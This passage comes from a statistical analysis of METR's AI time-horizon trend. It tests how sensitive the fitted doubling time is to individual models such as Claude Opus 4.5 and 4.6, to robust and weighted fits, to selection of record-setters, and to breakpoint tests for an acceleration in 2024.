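- With uncorrected values throughout, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 14.5 hours, and adding it takes the doubling time from 120 days to 103.
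- If the correction lowered Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left the three older models alone, adding Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes takes the doubling time from 138 days to 114.

The mixed series therefore probably understates the effect of adding Opus 4.6. The doubling time with all five models varies less, from 103 to 114 days.

Adding another model makes the fitted doubling time slightly less sensitive to Opus 4.6. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart in February 2026, and Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6 implies that GPT-5.2 has a horizon of about six hours. Including it gives a doubling time of 113 days with Opus 4.6 at its central estimate, and 78 to 147 days across Opus 4.6's interval, compared with 70 to 154 days without GPT-5.2.

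### Leaving one model out

The simplest check is to drop each model in turn and refit the line. With Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, the results are:

| Model left out | Doubling time | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 days | 0.69 |
| o3 | 102 days | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 109 days | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 days | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 120 days | 0.48 |

Dropping the oldest model changes the doubling time slightly more than dropping the newest. The oldest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a little below the line at the left end, which makes the line steeper, just as a high point at the right end does. Anyone who worries that Opus 4.6 exaggerates the trend has as much reason to worry about starting the fit with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

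The last column combines a model's residual and its leverage in a single number. Cook's distance is

r²·L / (2s²(1 − L)²),

where r is the residual from the line fitted to all the models, L is the leverage and s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by N − 2. It measures how far the whole line moves when the model is left out, relative to the scatter of the points. Statisticians often take a closer look at points with a value above 1, and no model here reaches that.

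But Cook's distance is calculated as if the measured horizons were exact. For Opus 4.6, it is 1.2 if the model's horizon is 5 hours and 1.9 if it is 66 hours. The measurement is too uncertain to tell whether the model counts as influential by this rule.

At 66 hours, the fitted doubling time is 120 days without Opus 4.6, but between 59 and 70 days when any other single model is left out. The fast trend therefore depends on one model. Until later models arrive, a forecaster cannot tell whether that model is a lucky measurement or the start of faster growth.

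Dropping the newest model also makes the doubling time much less certain. The usual regression formula, which assumes independent errors of equal size, gives a 95% confidence interval of 66 to 688 days for the four-model fit without Opus 4.6, and 79 to 174 days with it included at 719 minutes. The model's late date gives it leverage over the slope, but also makes it the most informative point in the series. Including it shortens the estimated doubling time from 120 to 109 days, which is a small change compared with either interval and no good reason to announce an acceleration.

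### Robust fits

Robust methods limit the influence of outliers without removing them. A Huber fit squares residuals up to a chosen threshold, beyond which the penalty grows only linearly. With a threshold of half a doubling, it gives the same doubling times as least squares when Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 hours or 719 minutes, because every residual is below the threshold. When the horizon is 66 hours, the Huber fit gives a doubling time of 76 days, compared with 70 days for least squares.

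The improvement is so small because Opus 4.6 has already tilted the line towards itself. At 66 hours, it is 2.87 doublings above the old line but only 1.21 above the refitted one. Opus 4.5, which fitted the old trend, is now 1.37 doublings below the refitted line and has become the larger outlier. The Huber fit limits the pull of both models, so it also weakens Opus 4.5's pull back towards the slower trend. It limits only the effect of vertical distance, so Opus 4.6 still has extra influence on the slope because of its late date.

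The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the median, without using residuals. Extreme slopes make little difference to the median if they come from a small share of the pairs.

Five models form ten pairs, each with its own slope, and Opus 4.6 belongs to four of them. With Opus 4.6's time horizon at 719 minutes, the slopes range from 0.0053 to 0.0198 doublings per day, and their median gives a doubling time of 108 days. Moving Opus 4.6 to 66 hours raises all four of its slopes above the old median. The new median is halfway between 0.0112 and 0.0171, which gives a doubling time of 71 days. Moving Opus 4.6 to 5 hours instead gives 153 days.

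| Method | Opus 4.6 at 5 hours | At 719 minutes | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 154 days | 109 days | 70 days |
| Huber, threshold of half a doubling | 154 days | 109 days | 76 days |
| Theil–Sen | 153 days | 108 days | 71 days |
| Least squares, weighted by measurement error | 135 days | 115 days | 89 days |

Theil–Sen offers some protection against a single high measurement. In this example, its doubling time could not fall below about 64 days however high METR measured Opus 4.6, while the least-squares doubling time would keep falling. This limit would help if someone had entered 660 hours by mistake, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 contains no value extreme enough for the limit to matter.

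Each model is in 2/N of all pairs, so with twenty models one outlier affects only a tenth of the pairwise slopes. Theil–Sen would work well with that many models, but least squares would also be fairly safe.

Robust methods can be slow to detect a real speed-up in growth because they treat a minority of points that deviate from the trend as errors. Just after the slope changes, the first models on the new trend are such a minority. A method that ignored them would give a stable doubling time and miss the change until many more models followed the new trend.

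### Weights and lower bounds

Another remedy is to give uncertain measurements less weight. Weighted least squares divides each squared residual by the square of that model's measurement error, σ. Dividing the width of each model's 95% interval, measured in doublings, by 3.92 gives a rough σ of 0.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.37 for o3, 0.52 for GPT-5, 0.54 for Opus 4.5 and 0.95 for Opus 4.6.

In the weighted fit, Opus 4.6 has about 5% of the total weight, compared with 20% in an ordinary fit. The fitted doubling time is 115 days at Opus 4.6's central estimate and ranges from 89 to 135 days across that model's interval. Weighting is the most useful remedy in the table because it halves the effect of Opus 4.6 on the slope.

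These weights assume that all the scatter around the line comes from measurement error, but models also differ because companies release them at different stages and train them for different kinds of work. If those differences have a typical size of τ doublings, the right weight is 1/(σ² + τ²), and a larger τ brings the fit closer to ordinary least squares. A single σ also can't represent the lopsided interval of Opus 4.6, which extends 2.5 doublings upwards but only 1.3 downwards. Finally, because the newest models' time horizons are the least certain, a weighted fit gives more weight to older models and is slow to show a real acceleration.

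METR gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours". The five-model line gives 15.7 hours for 7 April 2026, taken here as the model's release date, so entering the model at exactly 16 hours would leave the doubling time at 109 days. This agreement wouldn't confirm the trend, because the suite's ceiling would lead to the same entry whether the true horizon were 16 hours or 60.

Censored regression handles this more sensibly. The models with ordinary estimates contribute their residuals as before. The model with a lower bound contributes the probability that its measured horizon exceeds 16 hours, given the fitted line. A steeper line raises that probability, so the bound can only push the slope up. If the typical scatter around the line is 0.31 doublings, as in the five-model fit, the doubling time becomes 103 days. If the scatter is 0.6 doublings, it becomes 99 days.

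The result therefore depends on an assumption about noise that can't be tested with only a handful of models. The lower bound is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the true value could be below 16 hours, which is the point above which METR considers measurements with this suite unreliable. Treating 16 hours as a lower bound is still better than treating it as an exact value or leaving the model out, but it provides little information about how far above the trend line the model might be.

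### Errors that models share

The calculations so far treat the errors in the horizons as independent, but they aren't, because all the models attempt the same tasks. The effect of shared errors on the slope depends on which models share them. If the whole suite is easier than METR thinks, every horizon is too high by the same factor, which moves the line up without changing its slope. Shared errors may partly explain why the five models lie so close to their line. Their typical scatter is 0.31 doublings, while their individual measurement errors range from 0.37 to 0.95. Five points can also line up by chance, so the small scatter is only weak evidence of shared errors.

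An error shared by only the newest models distorts the fitted doubling time more than an error in the newest model alone. The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both depend largely on the same few long tasks. If those tasks inflate only the Opus 4.6 estimate by half a doubling, a fitted doubling time of 109 days corresponds to a true one of 123 days. If they inflate both estimates by that much, the true doubling time is 134 days. Leaving out Opus 4.6 would not reveal the problem, because Opus 4.5 would still be in the fit with the same error.

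The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on METR's TH1.1 suite, just inside the TH1 suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR noted that the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks, so a change this large is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, handling outliers more carefully would not have made the two suites agree.

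### Why record-setting models tend to be lucky

METR's trend is about frontier models, meaning those that were state of the art when they came out. TH1 covered 33 models, 17 of them frontier, and TH1.1 covered 14, 11 of them frontier. METR left out some of the others because they were too far from the frontier to affect the trend much.

Selecting models by their measured horizons favours those whose horizons were overestimated. Suppose two companies release equally capable models at the same time and METR measures both with independent errors. The model with the higher estimate sets the record, and that estimate is too high by 0.56σ on average.

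The selection raises the fitted line, and because σ has grown over the years, it also makes the line steeper. With the rough values above, the average exaggeration would rise from 0.25 of a doubling for a model measured as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.54 for one measured as poorly as Opus 4.6. Over the 346 days between them, that increase would make a true doubling time of 120 days look like 109. The real effect is probably smaller, because competing models share many of their errors, and shared errors don't affect which model ranks highest.

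An overestimated record also keeps later models out of the fit. Suppose METR estimates a model's horizon at 12 hours when the true value is 8. If METR then correctly measures the next model at 11 hours, that model doesn't set a record, so a fit restricted to record-setters excludes it, even though it would have pulled the line back down. Fitting all the leading models released in a given period avoids this, but the forecaster then has to define "leading" without the same noisy estimates, for example by using other benchmarks.

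METR also selects which models to measure, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. On its tracker page, METR cautions that the chart should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. Missing models matter most at the end of the series, where even an ordinary result could have moved the slope noticeably.

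### What published robustness checks cover

In the reanalysis of November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the slope, because it adds the same 1.2 doublings to every y, which cancels out when the slope formula subtracts the average.

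Other variations affected the models unevenly. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, depending on the model. Even if the oldest of the five models in the example had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, with the others in between, the doubling time would fall only from 109 to about 103 days, a 6% change that is in line with the reported limit.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope substantially. One possible cause, according to ErnestScribbler, is that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but a task recorded at 8 hours would take a typical professional 16 hours. A model whose time horizon appears to have doubled three times, from one hour to eight, would then have doubled it four times, and a doubling time measured at 120 days would really be 90. ErnestScribbler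 could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, and asked METR for the necessary data.

The reanalysis also concerns only human times, so it does not show that the trend is robust to outlying models. The doubling time stays within 10% when the human times change, but it can still move from 70 to 154 days when the horizon of Opus 4.6 changes.

*TasteVal* (2026) does check the effect of leaving out models, but for a different measure. It compares AI systems with human experts in their judgement about experiments and expresses part of the result as a compute multiplier. It fits two lines to the multiplier, with a breakpoint between them, and finds a doubling time of 2.7 months after the breakpoint. For each change to the method, the sensitivity analysis repeats the fit on 1,000 random draws, in most cases choosing the breakpoint again for each draw.

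The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every change to the analysis. At least 91% of the draws showed a break in all cases but one. Leaving out the two newest models weakened the evidence for a break, lowering the share to 82%. Dropping two models is a stricter test than dropping one, because when only one of two high points at the end is removed, the other can still pull the fitted trend up.

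Although the median is stable, the growth rate is still uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, about a factor of three. *TasteVal* also measures a different ability on different tasks than METR does, so its result can't show that METR's trend would be equally stable under the same test.

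## Choosing the starting date and testing for a change of slope

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for one series: 196 days (1.9 doublings per year) for models released since 2019, 131 days (2.8) for those since 2023 and 89 days (4.1) for those since 2024. Each figure is an average over a different period, so a forecaster has to decide which period is the best guide to the future.

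### Windows and task suites

| Models released since | Suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 17 |
| 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 196 days | – | 14 |
| 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 14 |
| 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 11 |
| 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | fewer than 14 |
| 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | fewer than 11 |

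METR gave only the total number of frontier models for each suite. Leaving GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of those totals gives the counts since 2023.

Most of the difference between the 196-day and 89-day doubling times comes from the starting date. On TH1, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days. Also changing the suite shortens it to 89 days.

The start date matters so much because a fit that starts in 2023, unlike one that starts in 2024, includes a period when the TH1.1 estimates barely rose. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version has one of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later, so almost all of the 6.5 doublings since the first GPT-4 came after the end of 2023.

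The new suite lowered the estimates for the older models and raised those for the newer ones:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
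| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 to 89 days. Both GPT-4 versions date from 2023, so they cannot explain this drop. GPT-4o probably explains part of it, because OpenAI released it in May 2024, near the start of the period, and its estimated time horizon fell from about 9 minutes to 5. The two fits also use slightly different sets of models, so the drop is not due only to the tasks.

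The intervals in the first table understate the uncertainty of the short windows, because METR's bootstrap never changes which models are in the fit.

The choice of baseline also affects claims of a further acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

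### The suggested speed-up of 2024

Kwa and colleagues' early estimates of the doubling time depended on which years they included. Their exploratory work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months after they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Restricting it to 2024 models gave about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust, so they wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. These tasks allowed them to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the series back to 2019.

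The longer series produced the 207-day doubling time but did not show whether growth had sped up. On the full suite, the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in this faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 (six in METR's original report of March 2025). They said it was unclear whether the difference was noise and recommended a formal test for a change of slope. Using the faster trend moved their central forecast for month-long tasks from mid-2029 to around 2027.

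They did not fit a bent curve themselves. A straight line on the logarithmic scale already explained at least 96% of the variation among 12 frontier models, and they expected a curve with more parameters to overfit, following chance variation in past data and predicting badly.

When o3 was above the trend line, one critic made the opposite complaint in an online discussion. The earlier models had followed the straight line almost perfectly, but the first advance after METR published it did not, which suggested to the critic that the straight line was itself overfitted. The critic also calculated that, by announcement date, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.25 in the 98 days from o1 to o3, or a doubling every 84 days.

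A METR researcher replied that two models are too few to extrapolate from. One model can easily be off by a factor of two in its horizon or a couple of months in its date. It might work poorly with METR's agent software, or a company might release a slightly better model just before a rival releases a much better one. Such accidents average out over many models, so each new model is modest evidence about growth over the past year or two.

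The critic later withdrew part of the objection. The o3 model was an outlier relative to a line that started in 2019, but when the line started with GPT-3.5, leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the doubling time was about 130 days and o3 was basically on trend. Dropping the oldest models is defensible, since they could do little beyond tasks lasting seconds, but it also removes much of the evidence for the slower rate.

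By January 2026, METR had measured several models that did not exist when it first suggested the speed-up. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in 273 days on both TH1 and TH1.1. At one doubling every 207 days, it would have doubled 1.3 times. Even the lower end of the TH1.1 interval for Opus 4.5, 170 minutes, would mean 1.5 doublings. This is better evidence of a speed-up than the original seven models, because the faster growth continued after people had noticed it, but it still compares only two models.

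### Finding a breakpoint and testing it

The formal test compares a straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

log₂ H(t) = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. For each τ, least squares finds the best a, b and c. To estimate the breakpoint, the analyst repeats the fit for many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS).

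If the analyst had fixed the date in advance, an ordinary t-test would show whether c differs from zero. After a search, that test finds a change of slope too often, because random scatter nearly always makes the series look somewhat bent at some date, and the search picks the date where it looks most bent. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published critical values that allow for the search, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the approach to several breaks. These values assume a long series, so with a dozen models it is safer to simulate many straight trends with random scatter, run the whole search on each and count how often it finds a bend at least as large as the observed one.

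Information criteria take a different route and charge a price for each extra parameter. The two common ones are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. A straight line has two parameters and the bent line four, since the breakpoint counts as one. With 12 models, the bent line has the lower BIC only if it reduces the RSS by at least 34%.

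Comparing BIC values is a rather lenient test when the breakpoint is chosen by searching the data. If 12 evenly spaced models scattered randomly around a straight trend, the bent line would have a lower BIC than the straight one in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. A lower BIC is a reason to take a break seriously, but it is a weaker standard than a significance test at the usual 5% level.

### What a dozen models can reveal

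The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real change. The table below is for a hypothetical series in which companies release a frontier model every 90 days and the doubling time falls from 210 to 120 days halfway through. The scatter is the typical distance of a model from the true trend, and the test uses the 5% significance level. The figures are approximate and assume independent errors.

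| Frontier models | Scatter, in doublings | Power if the date is known | Power if the date is searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 55% | about 25% |
| 12 | 0.3 | 80% | about 50% |
| 15 | 0.3 | over 95% | about 90% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 20% | about 10% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 30% | about 15% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 55% | about 30% |

With 12 models, the change of slope has to be about 2.3 standard errors from zero to be significant if the date is known, but about 3.3 if the analyst has searched for the date. The test's power improves quickly with more models because each one also lengthens the series.

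A break is easiest to detect halfway through the series. If it comes three quarters of the way through, the change of slope is about a third smaller relative to its standard error. A break just before the last one or two models is practically undetectable, even though those models have the most leverage on the fitted slope. A breakpoint test is therefore little help to a forecaster who has just seen an outlier, and a result of "no significant break" from 10 or 12 models is almost no evidence about whether growth has sped up.

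### Epoch AI's April 2024 break

The research institute Epoch AI has a longer series, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyses 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but fits the trend only to the 17 that set a new record.

Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and fitted two joined lines for each. The lines fitted best with the break at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch rounds this to a 90% acceleration.

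| | Straight line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Epoch converted the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. It then resampled the frontier points with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

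The redrawing is a good check that no single model produces the break, but it does not correct for the search. It also somewhat favors the bent line, because a draw usually contains some models twice and the criteria count each copy as independent evidence.

The published AIC values allow a rough correction for the search over dates. They imply that the bend reduces the RSS by about 42%, although the straight line already explains about 94% of the variation. If Epoch had fixed the date in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. Allowing for the search raises it to about 0.04, just below the 5% threshold. The calculation also treats the 17 points as independent, which they are not, because they are successive records on overlapping benchmarks.

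The slower line before the break is a bigger source of doubt. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before 8 April 2024, and three of those came out within two months of each other around the start of 2022. Their scores are also very uncertain. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, is 27 points wide, more than three years of growth at the earlier rate.

The 8.3 points a year for these six models is an average of a fast rise and a plateau. From the three earliest models to GPT-4 in March 2023, the index rose 13 to 17 points a year, depending on which of the three is the starting point. It then gained less than one point in the year up to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch's table is therefore also compatible with growth of about 15 points a year throughout, except for a pause of roughly a year after GPT-4.

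Two joined lines cannot represent a pause, so Epoch's comparison could not have detected one. Epoch reports that leaving out models from before 2023 hardly changes its conclusions, but a series that starts with GPT-4 begins with the plateau. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be gradual and not start at a single breakpoint, which is a related limit of the method.

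Growth after early 2024 is about the same whether the data show a break or a pause, so the distinction matters less for extending the trend than for judging how growth could later slow. If growth moved to a faster rate in 2024, the cause might run out and growth could fall back to the old rate. If 2023 was a pause, there is no slower normal rate to return to, but another pause is possible.

### Dating the break on METR's data

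Epoch applied the same method to METR's TH1 horizons and found a smaller acceleration, 40%, starting in October 2024. An online analysis, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, also fitted two joined lines to METR's record-setting models, which gave a lower BIC than a single line. The analysis then refitted both versions a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the models, and the bent line usually remained the better fit.

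A commenter with experience of such regressions warned that the location of the bend is rarely stable, so the author re-estimated it on reduced series, each with some models left out. The median date was late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023. This spread understates the uncertainty because any two reduced series share most of their models. For ordinary estimates, statisticians would double the spread to get a standard error.

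Another commenter called BIC arbitrary and proposed starting from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating them on the data. Epoch's Bayes factor of 5.7 for the ECI would turn those odds into 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break, a probability of 59%. Someone who started with even odds would reach 85%. The ECI result should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate considerably, but the final probability still depends on the starting odds.

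The date of the change matters because people use it to identify the cause. The most popular candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. This release date is close to Epoch's date for METR's series, but it is several months after the other estimates and just outside Epoch's interval for the ECI. An earlier estimate does not rule out reasoning models, because if they caused a sudden jump, a fit made of two connected lines could only approximate it by changing slope before the jump.

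Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the search for a date by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Epoch fitted this and seven other curves to the early part of a series, then scored each on how well it predicted the models of the following six months. The test penalises overfitting because a curve that fits noise in the early data will predict the later models badly.

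Epoch ran the comparison on the ECI, METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several continuously bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. Results were similar whether it used only record-setters or all the main releases, and whether it measured progress per model or per day. The second check matters because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

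This is the best evidence that the speed-up isn't just an artefact of fitting a bent line. But Epoch separated reasoning models from other models with hindsight, and most of its data start in 2023, so the plateau after GPT-4 strongly affects the slower line.

Agreement between the ECI and METR's series is also weaker confirmation of the 2024 acceleration than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that benchmarks are partly shaped by the models they measure, so a shared measurement artefact could explain the acceleration in both. Epoch similarly cautions that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models on the tasks directly.

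WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models for those conditions. The result would therefore be consistent with acceleration only in the kinds of work that companies train for. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch notes that a test on such a short period could easily miss a real break.

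## One-off jump, lasting shift or faster growth: what later models showed

Three Claude models from Anthropic prompted claims of faster growth: Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. A breakpoint test needs several models after the break, so it could not have settled any of these claims at the time. Newer results make it unlikely that Opus 4.5's measurement was just lucky. For Opus 4.6, the newer results fit a small lasting shift about as well as slightly faster growth. The evidence for a large speed-up comes mostly from models that Anthropic has not released.

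### Three equations for the same jump

Let y(t) be log₂ of the time horizon on date t, and suppose that a model released on date T lies J doublings above the old line a + t/D. The three explanations are:

- One-off jump: y(T) = a + T/D + J, but y(t) = a + t/D on every other date.
- Lasting shift: y(t) = a + t/D before T, and y(t) = a + J + t/D from T onwards.
- Faster growth: y(t) = a + t/D + c·max(0, t − τ), where c = 1/D′ − 1/D, τ is the date of the change and D′ is the new doubling time.

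A one-off jump can be a measurement error or a real exception, such as a model that happens to be unusually good at the kinds of tasks in the suite. A one-off jump and a lasting shift predict the same horizon on date T.

Faster growth can also produce the same horizon if it began early enough, because the gap reaches J once c(T − τ) = J. If the doubling time falls from 120 days to 90, a gap of one doubling takes 360 days to build up. If it falls to 60 days, the gap takes 120 days. Models released while the gap builds up should lie somewhat above the old line. A jump that follows several models on the old line is therefore evidence against faster growth as the only cause, though there are often only one or two such models.

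In this example, a model arrives on day 0 one doubling above a line with a 120-day doubling time. The table gives the predicted level of later models, in doublings above the old line's value on day 0. In the last column, the day-0 model's extra doubling was luck, but growth happened to speed up at the same time.

| Days after the jump | One-off jump, 120-day pace | Lasting shift, 120-day pace | No shift, 90-day pace |
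|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 180 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 360 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 540 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 720 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If the old line gives 4 hours on day 0, both the lasting shift and the faster growth give 64 hours on day 360. A forecaster can't use a model released around then to choose between them, however well METR measures it. By day 720, the lasting shift gives 512 hours and the faster growth gives 1,024 hours.

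Telling a one-off jump from a lasting shift is easier, because the two predictions differ by J for every later model. Suppose later models scatter around their trend by s doublings, following a normal distribution. If the next model lands r doublings above the old line, the odds in favour of a lasting shift change by a factor of

exp(J(2r − J)/(2s²)).

If the next model falls exactly halfway between the two predictions, the odds of a lasting shift over a one-off jump don't change. If the jump was one doubling and the next model is 0.8 doublings above the earlier trend line, those odds are multiplied by 28 when the scatter is 0.3 doublings, but only by 2.3 when it is 0.6.

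Small jumps take much longer to classify. Even if the old line is known exactly, it takes three later models to distinguish a lasting shift of 0.4 doublings from zero by two standard errors when the scatter is 0.3 doublings, and nine when it is 0.6. At one frontier model every 90 days, nine models take more than two years.

### Claude Opus 4.5: back to the earlier pace

Before Opus 4.5, growth looked only moderately fast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two hours on TH1. He also noted that the year had brought no very large jumps.

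Progress then looked even slower in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 173 minutes on TH1. That was 0.9 doublings above o3, which had come out 217 days earlier, a pace of one doubling every 247 days.

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 3 hours 13 minutes for Opus 4.5's release date, so Opus 4.5 is about 0.6 doublings above the line. Without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the line has a doubling time of 135 days, the same as Greenblatt's, and Opus 4.5 is only 0.2 doublings above it. Much of the apparent jump was therefore a return to the pace of early 2025 after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell below it.

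The jump did not appear at the 80% success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon was therefore almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of four to six for earlier models.

The forum contributor who thought people were updating too much on Opus 4.5 could not share the full calculation but did describe the method. It takes the rate of improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, assumes that the Opus models improve equally fast, and starts from Opus 4 to work out when the result for Opus 4.5 was due:

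| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected date |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4.5 months early |
| METR's average success rate | 2.4 months early |
| ECI | 1.3 months early |
| SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems | on time |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1 month late |

METR's TH1 values reproduce the first row. The horizon rose from 75 to 122 minutes in the 130 days between the two Sonnet models, or one doubling every 185 days. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from 86 minutes for Opus 4 to about 173 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's actual horizon was 289 minutes, which is 0.74 doublings higher, or 137 more days of growth at the same pace. The contributor concluded that a horizon of roughly 200 minutes would fit the other benchmarks better. The calculation is weakest in its assumed pace, which comes from only two Sonnet models.

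The jump disappeared six weeks later, when METR (2026) moved to a new task suite, TH1.1, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose much more than the one for Opus 4.5. On the new values, a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 predicts 8 hours 24 minutes for the release date of Opus 4.5. The model's estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, 0.7 doublings below the line. A line through three models is not very reliable, but on TH1 Opus 4.5 was slightly above the line through the same three models.

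The next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes. The TH1.1 line through the four models up to Opus 4.5, which has a 120-day doubling time, gives 6 hours 33 minutes for that date. The intervals are so wide that such a close match is luck. But GPT-5.2 clearly did not fall back towards three hours, so Opus 4.5 was not a fluke, and the match with the earlier line shows that it did not start much faster growth either.

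### Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival released the same day

METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The same four-model line gives nine hours for the model's release date, so the estimate was 0.7 doublings above the line. METR's correction in March reduced the gap to 0.4 doublings.

*AGI Progress Journal*, a private journal by akimakimov, compared the first estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon with a line through METR's whole series. The estimate was 1.95 times the line's value, or 1.43 standard deviations above it, which the journal treated as within normal variation. If the scatter is normally distributed, about one model in thirteen lies at least that far above the line. But the journal also calculated a doubling time of 49 days between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and suggested that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in getting agents to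 work on their own. Ordinary scatter is enough to explain the deviation without a breakthrough, and a doubling time based on two models 56 days apart mostly reflects their measurement errors.

The best evidence available in February came from another company's model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 6.5 hours, which is 0.5 doublings below the trend line. The geometric mean of the two models' first estimates is 0.1 doublings above the line.

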